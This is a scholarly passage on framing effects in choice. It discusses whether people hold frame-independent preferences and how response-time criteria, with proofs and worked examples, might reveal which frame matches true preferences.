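Most methods of finding the right frame assume that people have a preference that stays the same when the frame changes. This assumption could be wrong for three reasons. People may form their preferences while choosing, they may learn something different about the options from each frame, or they may have good reasons to value the same outcome differently when it is described differently. Each possibility implies something different about a majority reversal, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

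### Preferences formed during the choice

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff helped develop the idea that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already have. In 1991 Fischhoff contrasted the view that people know what they want on every question with the view that they have only a few basic values. On the second view, people must work out what their values imply whenever a question is unfamiliar, and the question's wording can affect which values they think of.

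Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's coffee mug experiment. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. At a price of $5, most students would therefore take the money under one frame and keep the mug under the other. Infante and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify this difference, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

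Many economists respond to such cases by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen if they had made no mistake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes an "inner rational agent", who has consistent preferences but is trapped inside a shell of human psychology. These economists use psychology to explain the mistakes, but they don't explain how the inner agent would arrive at consistent preferences.

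To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He cannot work out from these facts how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth, and Joe's values may not settle it. If they don't, SuperReasoner has no reason to rank either food first, but he still feels drawn to the one on prominent display. Choosing it would break no rule of reasoning, so even perfect reasoning might not remove the framing effect.

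If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, but Joe would not in any sense have held that preference all along.

Infante and colleagues make a similar objection to models that correct for distorted probability weights. Suppose a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose estimating how much the patient's answers overweight or underweight probabilities, and recalculating the best choice with the true probabilities. But a patient who has just read that a risk is 1% does not believe it is 5%, even if they choose as though it were. Infante and colleagues accept the calculation as a practical way to get consistent values for a decision, as long as nobody presents the result as what the patient really wanted.

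Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so it does not require an inner agent. This answers the objection about psychology, but attitudes can fit together in more than one way. A student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3 under both frames or at $7 under both.

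Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. When energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs objectively, whereas there is no objective ranking of a mug and $5.

McKenzie and colleagues describe people who have preferences, but incomplete ones, because their values are imprecise. Suppose someone looking for a flat thinks that a point of location is worth between two and three points of size. For this person, a flat that scores 5 for location and 5 for size is clearly better than one that scores 4 and 6, since it gains a point of location and loses only one of size. Compared with a flat that scores 4 and 7.5, it loses 2.5 points of size for one of location, and the person's values don't settle whether that is worth it. A frame that draws attention to location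 could then decide the choice without causing a mistake.

In a majority reversal, fewer than half of people choose x under frame g and fewer than half choose y under frame f, so neither option can have a majority who choose it under both frames. If everyone who switches lacks a preference, then neither option has a majority who prefer it, and neither frame is preference-consistent. Goldin and Reck's estimate for consistent choosers would then cover everyone who has a preference.

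Lacking a preference is different from being exactly indifferent. If students were exactly indifferent between a mug and $5, they should all take the money when the offer rises to $5.50. If they had no precise value for the mug within a wide range of prices, their choices could still reverse between frames after the increase. The same could happen if every student had a precise value for the mug but one frame distorted their choices by several dollars. Raising the offer can therefore rule out exact indifference, but it cannot show whether students lack a preference or a frame distorts their choices.

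Some economists use response times to test whether preferences themselves reverse. It would be more direct evidence against constructed preferences if people settled on the same option whichever frame they started with and however they reviewed their answers. Benjamin and colleagues found that when students saw their inconsistencies, they removed most of them, but someone with no preference could also do this by picking one answer and sticking to it.

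### Information that people take from the frame

People can learn different things from two descriptions even if each logically implies the other. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. A four-ounce measuring cup holding two ounces of water is both half full and half empty, but speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably infer that the cup was fuller before.

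Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. In an experiment by Duchon and colleagues, participants acting as supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked other people to describe a team's record to a manager, and these people were more likely to mention the successes if they knew the team was strong. A supervisor who reads about successes therefore has some evidence that the writer thinks well of the team.

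Many people think it is sensible to respond to such hints. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants considered a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought a patient would benefit from letting the doctor's choice of words influence them. In another experiment, 45% of participants rated the same ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". After seeing the two descriptions side by side, only 15% of all participants changed any of their ratings.

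If information leakage explains a majority reversal, people choose differently because the wordings give them different beliefs about the options, and they may still have a single fixed preference. The better frame is then the one that gives people the more accurate impression. In ordinary life, the choice of wording is often evidence about the options, much as a "best-seller" badge can be evidence of quality, but it isn't evidence when an experiment assigns wordings at random.

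Researchers could test this by telling participants that a coin toss had decided the wording. If participants believed it and the effect stayed the same, they could not be drawing deliberate conclusions from the speaker's choice of words, though they might still be responding out of habit.

Leakage explains the effects of describing a single object better than it explains the disease problem. In the disease problem, both programmes are worded in the same way, so a speaker who mentions lives saved does so for both the sure programme and the gamble. To explain the reversal by leakage, one would have to show why this wording suggests that the sure programme is better. McKenzie and colleagues know of no research that has established this.

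### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested another way the options in the disease problem might differ between frames. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On this reading, the sure programme saves 200 people or more under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second, while the gamble saves 200 on average under both. Someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible on average would then have good reason to choose the sure programme in the first case and the gamble in the second.

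Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people in each group, a reduction of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.293).

In another experiment, Mandel had people choose an option and then asked how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of the participants, 64% said they had read it as "at least". The framing effect appeared in this group but not among people who said they had read the number as exact. This fits the hypothesis, but people may have reported whichever reading justified their choice.

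In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (writing as Joe and Leif, 2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". They also report results from a colleague's classes, where the materials include that word. Among 250 students over two years, a majority (63%) chose the sure programme under the lives-saved wording, but only a minority (25%) did under the deaths wording.

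Another way to remove the ambiguity is to describe the sure programme in full. Kühberger notes that the original problem gives both possible results of the gamble but only half the result of the sure programme. In a 2001 study by Druckman, the framing effect disappeared when the sure programme was described as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die".

Later experiments reached a different result. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) reports a framing effect even when both options were fully described, although that comparison had only 97 participants. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports a repeat of the study with 1,697 US adults, 477 of whom saw full descriptions.

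Each participant made four choices between a sure option and a gamble with the same average result. The choices concerned a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied whether the wording was about gains or losses, and whether each option's description gave its good part, its bad part or both. With 600 lives at stake, for example, the good part of the sure option is that 200 people live and the bad part is that 400 do not. The table shows how often people chose the gamble.

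| What the descriptions included | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original pattern: half of the sure option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both parts of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Good part of the sure option, bad part of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Bad part of the sure option, good part of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% |

Full descriptions cut the gap between the two wordings from 23.7 percentage points to 9.9. DeKay suggests that earlier studies may have missed the remaining effect because they were small, usually with fewer than 100 people seeing full descriptions. They also often took place in other countries and used different procedures.

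What the descriptions left out affected choices much more than whether they used gain or loss wording. With gain wording ("saved") throughout, the gamble's share rose from 11.3% to 62.0%, reversing the majority choice. In the first two rows, most choices went to the sure option under both wordings, unlike in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, where changing "saved" to "die" reversed the majority.

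The "at least" reading correctly predicts the contrast between the last two rows. If at least 400 people will not be saved, the sure option looks worse. If there is at least a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, the gamble looks better. But the same prediction follows if people are drawn to positively described options, whether or not they misunderstand the numbers. DeKay points out that the simplest versions of the two explanations make identical predictions in all these problems.

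Neither simple version explains why gain and loss wording still produced different choices when the descriptions were complete. DeKay can account for this by assuming that people respond to the tone of even complete descriptions. On this assumption, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die".

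DeKay found a framing effect that persists when the options are described fully and exactly, which counts against the "at least" reading. That reading could still explain part of the original effect. McKenzie and colleagues add that the reading is implausible for gambles with money, where people show a similar framing effect but have little reason to think that a stated sum is a minimum.

### One outcome under two descriptions

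The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that it is the same outcome. His main example is Agamemnon in the play by Aeschylus, who must either sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or abandon his fleet. He prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Let o be the sacrifice, F₁(o) and F₂(o) the sacrifice under its two descriptions, and A the alternative of abandoning the fleet. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", his preferences are

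F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o).

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would be cyclical if F₁(o) and F₂(o) were the same thing, but he holds that people have preferences over outcomes under a description. Each description brings out reasons that are easy to overlook under the other. A person facing a complicated choice should be open to all these reasons, and may end up with conflicting preferences.

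Agamemnon has strong preferences under both descriptions and reasons for each, whereas Joe may lack preferences when he chooses between cake and fruit. No speaker has given Agamemnon new information by choosing one description over the other. But he can act only once, and his preferences do not determine what he should do. McKenzie and colleagues class such cases as unresolved conflicts of value and say that the theory of how to choose rationally in such conflicts is far from settled.

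Bermúdez also applies the idea to self-control. Someone may prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, yet prefer the larger one when it is framed as "having resisted temptation". Thinking of it this way can help the person wait. One could object that resisting temptation is valuable in itself and so belongs in any full description of the outcome. The person would then have an ordinary preference for waiting, which they overlooked when they thought only about the reward.

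If Bermúdez is right about a particular case in which the majority choice reverses between frames, neither majority has made a mistake, and there is no preference independent of the descriptions for either frame to reflect. He does not extend this defence to the disease problem, because he thinks people there usually fail to notice that the two frames describe the same options. Kühberger also doubts that different preferences are easy to defend when a project is described in one frame as having a 70% chance of success and in the other as having a 30% chance of failure.

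The psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Kevin Holmes reply that many simple framing effects are rational too, but for a different reason. They argue that Bermúdez concentrates on one person's reasoning and neglects communication. In one experiment they cite, people who read a news story describing crime as a beast were more likely to favour stronger enforcement than people whose story described it as a virus. Merely bringing beasts or viruses to mind had no such effect, which suggests that people were interpreting what the writer meant about crime.

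People tend to infer from sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math" that boys set the standard. In one study, only people who could recognise what such a sentence implied about the writer's beliefs showed a significant framing effect. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe their own work on such sentences as the first direct test of whether these inferences produce the framing effects.

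This reply supports the idea that people take information from frames, but not that they value one known outcome in two ways. When a sentence leads someone to infer that boys are better at mathematics, that person has formed a new belief. The reply also does not explain cases like Agamemnon's, in which a person alternates between two descriptions without hearing either from anyone else.

Bermúdez's claim would not apply to people who see both descriptions together and decide they should have given the same answer to both. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people with conflicting answers to the disease problem typically want to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch, 69% and 47% of those who showed the framing effect later said they should have treated the two versions the same.

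McKenzie and colleagues gave participants both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. The sure programme was chosen by 71% under the lives-saved wording and 55% under the deaths wording, and about 20% of participants showed the framing effect. These participants rated answering the versions differently at 1.3 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), while the others rated it at 0.1. Reading an argument for consistent answers and another for seeing the problem from several perspectives made almost no difference.

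So a substantial share of the people who show the effect do not regard it as an error. This only weakly supports Bermúdez, since people may defend answers they have just given even without good reasons for them. McKenzie and colleagues also counted only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult test of their understanding of the arguments.

### Choosing a frame without a preference to match

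Even if people have no preference, someone still has to choose a frame. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler give the example of a cafeteria director who has to put the food in some order, knowing that the order affects what customers take. If the customers have no settled preferences, the director cannot give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that a well-meaning director's only reasonable policy is to choose the order she thinks will make customers best off.

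In their later work, Thaler and Sunstein add that the cafeteria's customers should be better off as judged by themselves, meaning by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that the order of the food might still influence such people, as it does SuperReasoner, their imagined perfect reasoner. The cafeteria director would then have no independent standard for choosing the order.

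Robert Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. Infante and colleagues recommend this approach as a way to respect people's choices without assuming anything about what lies behind them. They also question whether economists should address their advice to a planner who wants to make people better off. If public officials are instead agents of the citizens, the citizens can decide what they want officials to do. People who know that their choices sometimes depend on context may still want officials to respect those choices.

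This standard avoids the question of which frame matches people's preferences, but it often provides no basis for choosing a frame. The cafeteria offers the same cake and fruit at the same prices in either order, so customers have the same opportunities. One frame can be better than another by this standard only if the frames differ in what people can actually obtain, for example because one requires a form that some people cannot complete.

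The director therefore needs another reason for her decision, such as customers' health or the cost of the food. An employer setting a pension default is in the same position. The default affects how much employees save, whether or not they already had a view about it. The employer can defend automatic enrolment by arguing that it gives people more money in retirement. But if the employees whose choices depend on the default have no preference, the employer cannot also claim to be giving them what they wanted.

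## The view that response times show which frame fits preferences

If people have a preference that stays the same across frames, the time they take to choose may help reveal it. Choice frequencies show how often option x has higher utility than option y, but not by how much. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times to infer the size of the difference. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close, so a fast choice suggests a large utility difference.

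Psychologists first documented this pattern in tasks with a right answer. For example, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Later studies found the same pattern in choices between colours, between lotteries and between payments at different dates. The argument below assumes that the pattern holds equally well under every frame, though it may not.

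If the momentary utility difference is D, the person answers after c(|D|) seconds, where c, the chronometric function, decreases as |D| grows. If c(|D|) = 2/|D|, for instance, the person takes two seconds when |D| is 1 and one second when it is 2. The observer needs to know only that larger differences give faster choices, not the formula for c.

In this model, response time depends on the momentary difference in utility between x and y, not on the mean difference. If it depended on the mean, someone who faced the same pair repeatedly would always take equally long. Adding unrelated noise would make the times vary, but choices of x and choices of y would then be equally fast on the whole, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say is inconsistent with the data. In their model, the same randomness determines both the choice and its speed, so when someone who prefers x chooses y, the speed of that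 choice indicates how far ahead y was at that moment.

### The response-time criterion

Imagine starting a clock at the beginning of every repetition and counting how many choices of each option the person has made by each time t. Let X(t) be the probability that the person has chosen x by time t, and Y(t) the probability that they have chosen y. Option x meets the response-time criterion if

X(t) ≥ Y(t) for every t.

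At the latest response times, when every choice has been made, this condition requires only that the person chooses x at least half the time. The new information comes from applying the condition at earlier times.

Choices of y can be somewhat faster than choices of x without violating the criterion. If the person picks x 60% of the time, there are 1.5 choices of x for every choice of y. So if 20% of the x choices come within one second, up to 30% of the y choices can as well. If the person picks x half the time, the share of y choices made by any given time can't exceed the share of x choices made by then. If the person picks x 90% of the time, the share of y choices can be up to nine times the share of x choices.

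Comparing average response times is not enough. Suppose that in 100 repetitions a person chooses x 60 times, always after two seconds, and y 40 times, 35 of them after five seconds and five after one second. Choices of y take 4.5 seconds on average, compared with two seconds for x. But x fails the test because after one second the person has chosen y five times and x not at all. Those five fast choices might come from moments when the person favored y very strongly.

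The person need not choose x more often than y at every response time. They could choose y more often in choices that take two to three seconds, as long as x had a large enough lead among faster choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare their approach to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which requires choices to agree across frames. A test that required a majority for x at every response time would be closer to that rule, but it would be conclusive less often.

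### Why the criterion reveals a preference

If x meets the criterion, one can match every choice of y with a different choice of x that was at least as fast. In each matched pair, x's lead in utility was at least as large as y's, so the two values of D add up to zero or more. Any unmatched choices of x add to the total. The mean of D therefore cannot be negative.

The proof makes this precise. Take any lead v above zero, and let t be the time a choice takes when one option is ahead by v. By time t, the person has chosen x if D is at least v, and y if D is −v or lower. The criterion therefore says that

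P(D ≥ v) ≥ P(D ≤ −v) for every v > 0.

For a lead of any size, x is at least as likely as y to be ahead by that much. The condition no longer includes the chronometric function, which only served to match each response time with a lead.

Earlier, we wrote the mean utility difference as pA − (1 − p)B, where A and B are the average leads of x and y when they are ahead. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve showing how likely it is to exceed each value. Applying this to both terms gives

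u(x) − u(y) = ∫₀^∞ [P(D ≥ v) − P(D ≤ −v)] dv.

The criterion implies that the expression in brackets is never negative, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x is strictly ahead at some time, as it always is when the person chooses x more than half the time, the expression is positive over a range of leads, so u(x) > u(y). The proof doesn't assume that the noise is symmetric or has any other particular shape.

This approach assumes that x and y share a chronometric function, as Benkert and colleagues point out. Otherwise, equally fast choices of x and y need not mean equally large leads. The approach allows the function to differ between frames, so a confusing description that slows down every choice is not a problem.

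The last step, from the mean of D to the preference, uses the zero-mean condition that the random term ε averages zero. Within a single frame, this condition holds almost by definition, because an analyst can count any nonzero average as part of the options' utility. It becomes a substantial assumption if the analyst also assumes that u(x) − u(y) is the same under two frames. The frames may then change how much D varies and how lopsided its distribution is, but not its mean.

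For a population, the criterion shows which option has the higher average utility. In the earlier example of 60 people who slightly prefer x and 40 who strongly prefer y, the 40 should answer faster, so x would fail the criterion even though most people prefer it. This interpretation also requires that people's general response speed be unrelated to which option they prefer. If supporters of y tended to answer all questions faster, their preferences would look stronger than they are.

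### What failing the criterion means

In the example with five fast choices of y, neither option meets the criterion, because y is ahead after one second and x is ahead at the end. Suppose a two-second choice means a lead of 1 and a five-second choice means a lead of 0.5. A one-second choice must then mean a lead of more than 1, but these assumptions don't determine how much more.

- If it means a lead of 2, the mean of D is (60 × 1 − 35 × 0.5 − 5 × 2)/100 = +0.325.
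- If it means a lead of 10, the mean is (60 × 1 − 35 × 0.5 − 5 × 10)/100 = −0.075.

Both versions fit all the choices and response times, but they imply opposite preferences.

The same argument works whenever each option is ahead at some time. Stretching the utility scale enough where y is ahead makes the mean of D negative, and stretching it enough where x is ahead makes the mean positive. Neither change alters the choices or the order of the response times. For one pair of options under one frame, the criterion therefore identifies every preference that choices and response times can reveal without further assumptions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, also say that no conclusion follows when the condition fails.

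When a direct comparison of x and y is inconclusive, a third option z can sometimes help. If response times show that the person prefers x to z and z to y, the person must also prefer x to y.

In the earlier lottery example, the person took the sure payment 60% of the time, although the ticket had the higher mean utility. The sure payment's utility never exceeded the ticket's by more than 0.83. If the response time is 2/|D| seconds, the person never takes the sure payment in under 2.4 seconds, but takes the ticket within that time on about 20% of occasions. The cumulative share of ticket choices remains higher until about three seconds. The sure payment therefore fails the criterion, so the analyst does not wrongly conclude that the person prefers it. The ticket also fails, because the person does not choose it a majority of the time, so the analyst does not learn that its mean utility is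 higher.

### Four outcomes for two frames

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest in a single sentence that their criterion might be used to detect which of two frames is more in line with true preferences. Suppose most choices go to x under frame f and to y under frame g. Since the criterion requires a majority, only x can meet it under f, and only y can meet it under g. The criterion may therefore be met under both frames, only under f, only under g, or under neither.

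| x meets the criterion under f | y meets the criterion under g | What follows if the preference is fixed and the noise averages zero under both frames |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The person prefers x, so only f is preference-consistent |
| No | Yes | The person prefers y, so only g is preference-consistent |
| No | No | Testing each frame separately does not show which option the person prefers |
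| Yes | Yes | This cannot happen, so at least one assumption is false |

If only x meets the criterion, the analyst also learns about the choices under g. The person must have chosen y more often than x but by smaller margins on average, so the noise under g is skewed. The evidence for x comes from f, not from y's failure to meet the criterion under g, and it applies to g only because the analyst assumes that the person's preference is the same under both frames.

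If neither option meets the criterion, one of the frames is still consistent with the person's preferences, unless the person is exactly indifferent. But separate tests cannot show which frame it is.

Pooling the frames can sometimes settle the matter, if the same chronometric function applies under both. Since D has the same mean under each frame, it also has that mean in the pooled choices. Suppose the example with five fast choices of y describes frame f, and that under g the person chooses x 40 times after one second and y 60 times after three seconds. Neither option meets the criterion under its own frame. The pooled counts are:

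| By | Choices of x | Choices of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 40 | 5 |
| 2 seconds | 100 | 5 |
| 3 seconds | 100 | 65 |
| 5 seconds | 100 | 100 |

Option x is never behind and is ahead for most of the time, so the person prefers x. The pooled choice frequencies alone, at 50% each, would have suggested indifference.

If x meets the criterion under f and y meets it under g, the mean of D is positive under f and negative under g. No fixed preference with zero-mean noise can produce this, however skewed the noise, because the mean would be u(x) − u(y) under both frames. Either the frames change the mean utility difference, or response times do not reflect utility differences in the way the model assumes.

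This outcome can refute the model, unlike data on one pair under one frame. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that any pattern of choices and response times for a single pair fits some version of their model.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use a similar argument for cycles. If response times reveal that someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, no transitive preference can explain the data, whatever the noise, so they conclude that the person's preferences form a cycle. Applied to two frames, this argument would imply that the preference depends on the frame. However, a person with one fixed preference could produce the same data if a frame distorted their choices.

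### The two-frame example with response times

In the earlier two-frame example, the person chose x 60% of the time under f and 40% under g, with a mean utility difference D of +0.2 under both. D was +1 or −1 under f, and +2 or −1 under g.

With the formula 2/|D|, every choice under f takes two seconds. By then the person has chosen x 60% of the time and y 40%, so x meets the criterion. Under g, choices of x take one second and choices of y take two. Option y fails the criterion because x is ahead after one second, and x fails because it ends with only 40% of choices. The analyst can conclude that the person prefers x and that f is the preference-consistent frame.

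The smoothed version of the example gives the same result.

| Time | Chosen x under f | Chosen y under f | Chosen x under g | Chosen y under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 seconds | 15% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 4 seconds | 37.5% | 20% | 32% | 30% |
| 8 seconds | 48.75% | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| No limit | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Under f, x is ahead from the first choice to the last. Under g, y overtakes x only after about 4.4 seconds.

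That example was one of four explanations for the same pair of choice frequencies. Response times separate some of them.

| Explanation | x under f | y under g | What the analyst concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames change only the noise; the person prefers x | Meets the criterion | Fails | The person prefers x, correctly |
| Frames change only the noise; the person prefers y | Fails | Meets the criterion | The person prefers y, correctly |
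| The person prefers x; g lowers the mean | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion | The means differ |
| The person prefers y; f raises the mean | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion | The means differ |

The analyst can now distinguish the two noise-only explanations from each other and from a shift in the mean. The last two explanations remain indistinguishable because their distributions of D are identical.

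### Why the criterion always succeeds with symmetric noise

Suppose D is symmetric around a mean m that is zero or positive. The value as far above m as −v is below it is 2m + v. By symmetry,

P(D ≤ −v) = P(D ≥ 2m + v) ≤ P(D ≥ v).

The inequality holds because 2m + v is at least as large as v. Option x therefore meets the criterion whenever its mean utility is at least as high as y's. For example, if D is spread evenly from −0.8 to 1.2, x is ahead by at least 0.5 on 35% of occasions and y on 15%.

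An economist who believes in logit or probit therefore loses nothing by using the criterion, since it identifies the same preference as the model if the belief is right and may prevent a mistake if the belief is wrong, as it does in the lottery example. But meeting the criterion does not show that the noise is symmetric, because x also meets it in the smoothed example under f, where the noise is slightly skewed.

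The criterion also succeeds in the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decision times in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for x or a boundary for y. Let μ be the average speed at which it moves towards x, σ² the variance of its random movement per unit of time, and b(t) the distance from the starting point to either boundary. When b(t) shrinks over time, the odds of choosing x over y at time t are

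exp(2μb(t)/σ²).

These odds are always above one if μ is positive, so x is the more likely choice at every response time. When the boundaries stay fixed, the two choices have identical distributions of response times, and the option chosen more often again meets the criterion.

If the majority choice switches from x under frame f to y under frame g, and the noise is symmetric under both frames, then x always meets the criterion under f and y always meets it under g. Response times can then show that the mean has changed, but not which frame to trust. They can identify one frame only if the noise is skewed under the other.

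Randomness in the response times themselves, such as from a late key press or imprecise recording by the computer, also matters more in these cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that an option that meets the criterion still meets it if one multiplies every response time by a random factor unrelated to utility. The criterion therefore still gives correct verdicts under such randomness when the noise in utility is symmetric, but it can still give a false verdict when that noise is skewed.

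In the extreme case, response times are unrelated to utility differences. Choices of x and y are then equally fast on the whole, so the option with the majority meets the criterion under every frame. Any majority reversal would look like a change in the mean. In the two-frame example, y would wrongly appear to be preferred under g, because the times would not show that choices of x came from larger leads.

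### When a frame moves the mean

The main limitation is that a frame may change the mean utility difference itself. If a frame adds b to the appeal of x, the momentary difference becomes

D = u(x) − u(y) + b + ε.

Even if ε averages zero, the criterion reveals the distorted preference, given by the sign of u(x) − u(y) + b, rather than the sign of u(x) − u(y).

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a shop's badge for y lowers the mean from +1 to −1. Since the noise in that example is symmetric, y meets the criterion with the badge, and choices of y are fast and frequent enough to look like those of someone who really prefers it. The response times don't show that a badge caused this. If the analyst also observes choices without the badge, x meets the criterion there, and the conflict shows that something has shifted. But the analyst still needs a reason other than response times to trust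 the choices made without the badge.

A shift in the mean can also go unnoticed. The choices and response times in the two-frame example have at least two explanations:

| | Frames change only the noise | f adds 0.32 to the appeal of x |
|---|---|---|
| D under f | +1 (60%) or −1 (40%) | +1 (60%) or −1 (40%) |
| D under g | +2 (40%) or −1 (60%) | +1.2 (40%) or −1 (60%) |
| Lead behind a two-second choice | 1 | 1 |
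| Lead behind a one-second choice | 2 | 1.2 |
| Mean of D under f | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Mean of D under g | +0.2 | −0.12 |
| Undistorted u(x) − u(y) | +0.2 | −0.12 |
| Preference-consistent frame | f | g |

Both explanations predict the same choices at the same speeds. In both, faster choices reflect larger leads, x meets the criterion under f, and neither option meets it under g. But in the second explanation, f distorts the person's preference and g does not. The conclusion that f is preference-consistent therefore depends on the assumption that neither frame moves the mean, and response times cannot confirm that assumption.

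This assumption is plausible if a frame only makes people more or less careful, or makes them notice some considerations erratically, but it is much less plausible for many frames that interest economists. The changed starting point in the disease problem and the bonus in Cheung and Masatlioglu's model both move the mean, and Benkert and colleagues represent defaults as biasing the distribution of D towards one option. In all these accounts, the criterion could correctly identify what people favour under each frame and still not show what they would favour without the distortion.

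Response times can still help if the analyst assumes how the distortions are related. Suppose the noise is symmetric under both frames, though its size may differ between them, and the mean of D is positive under f. Then x leads by more than twice the mean exactly as often as y leads. A choice made at the time when the number of x choices so far equals the total number of y choices therefore reflects a lead of exactly twice the mean, so an earlier time indicates a larger mean. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use such times to compare preferences across different pairs of options, but the reasoning also applies to one pair under two frames if both frames have the same chronometric function.

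For example, let D be spread evenly from −1.7 to 2.3 under f and from −0.6 to 0.4 under g. The person chooses x 57.5% of the time under f and 40% under g. The average is 48.75%, which suggests a slight preference for y. With the formula 2/|D|, however, the relevant time is 3.3 seconds for x under f and 10 seconds for y under g, so the mean of D is further from zero under f. If the frames shift D by equal amounts in opposite directions, the person must prefer x. The means are +0.3 and −0.1, so under this assumption the undistorted difference is +0.1, which f raises by 0.2 and g lowers by 0.2. But if f raised D by 0.4 and g had no effect, someone who prefers y would produce the same choices and response times.

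## Whether a fast choice means a strong preference under every frame

The response-time criterion treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. There is good evidence that people take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. But the criterion also assumes that equally fast choices of x and y reflect equally strong preferences. There is much less evidence for this, and a frame could plausibly make it false.

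### Close choices take longer

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, studied choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing money. They estimated a taste from each participant's choices, such as how heavily the person weighed losses against gains, and calculated how far each question was from that person's point of indifference. In every data set, average response times peaked at indifference and fell on either side, whether participants had three seconds, ten seconds or as long as they liked.

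Even a single response time gave some information about a person's loss aversion. Konovalov and Krajbich asked 61 people to accept or decline a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50, and 44 declined. Those who declined faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 choices in the experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted, but with so few people it could be due to chance.

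These results compare different questions or different people. The criterion depends on a more specific claim, that when one person answers the same question repeatedly, the faster answers come when the difference in utility between the options is larger. Nobody can observe this momentary difference, but people should be more likely to change an answer they gave when it was small. In a risk experiment that asked every question twice, the median response time was 2.36 seconds for answers that participants later reversed and 1.4 seconds for answers they repeated. For choices about delayed payments, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. Both differences remained after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for how close the options were on average.

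However, they estimated utilities with a logit model, which assumes symmetric noise. The criterion is most useful when noise is asymmetric, so a better test of the chronometric function would not assume symmetry. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, ran such a test by giving people choices with a known right answer. Their 119 participants each made 120 choices between two lines and earned more for choosing a longer line, so they all had reason to prefer the longer one.

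Participants were slower when the lines were closer in length and when they chose wrongly. A wrong choice added about as much time as making the difference between the lines five to seven pixels smaller, in an experiment where the differences ranged from 1 to 40 pixels. This fits the chronometric function well, since a mistaken choice should be slow if the shorter line seems only slightly longer. But the extra time for errors shrank during the session, and most of it was gone by the last trial. An analyst who needs many repetitions from one person may therefore be relying on a pattern that fades with repetition.

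Other results from the experiment show that response times do not measure value alone. For the same difference in length, people took longer to choose between longer lines, although the same amount of money was at stake. When the payment per pixel doubled, people became slightly slower, if anything. An analyst who compared response times under the two payment schemes might conclude that people cared less about the difference when more money depended on it.

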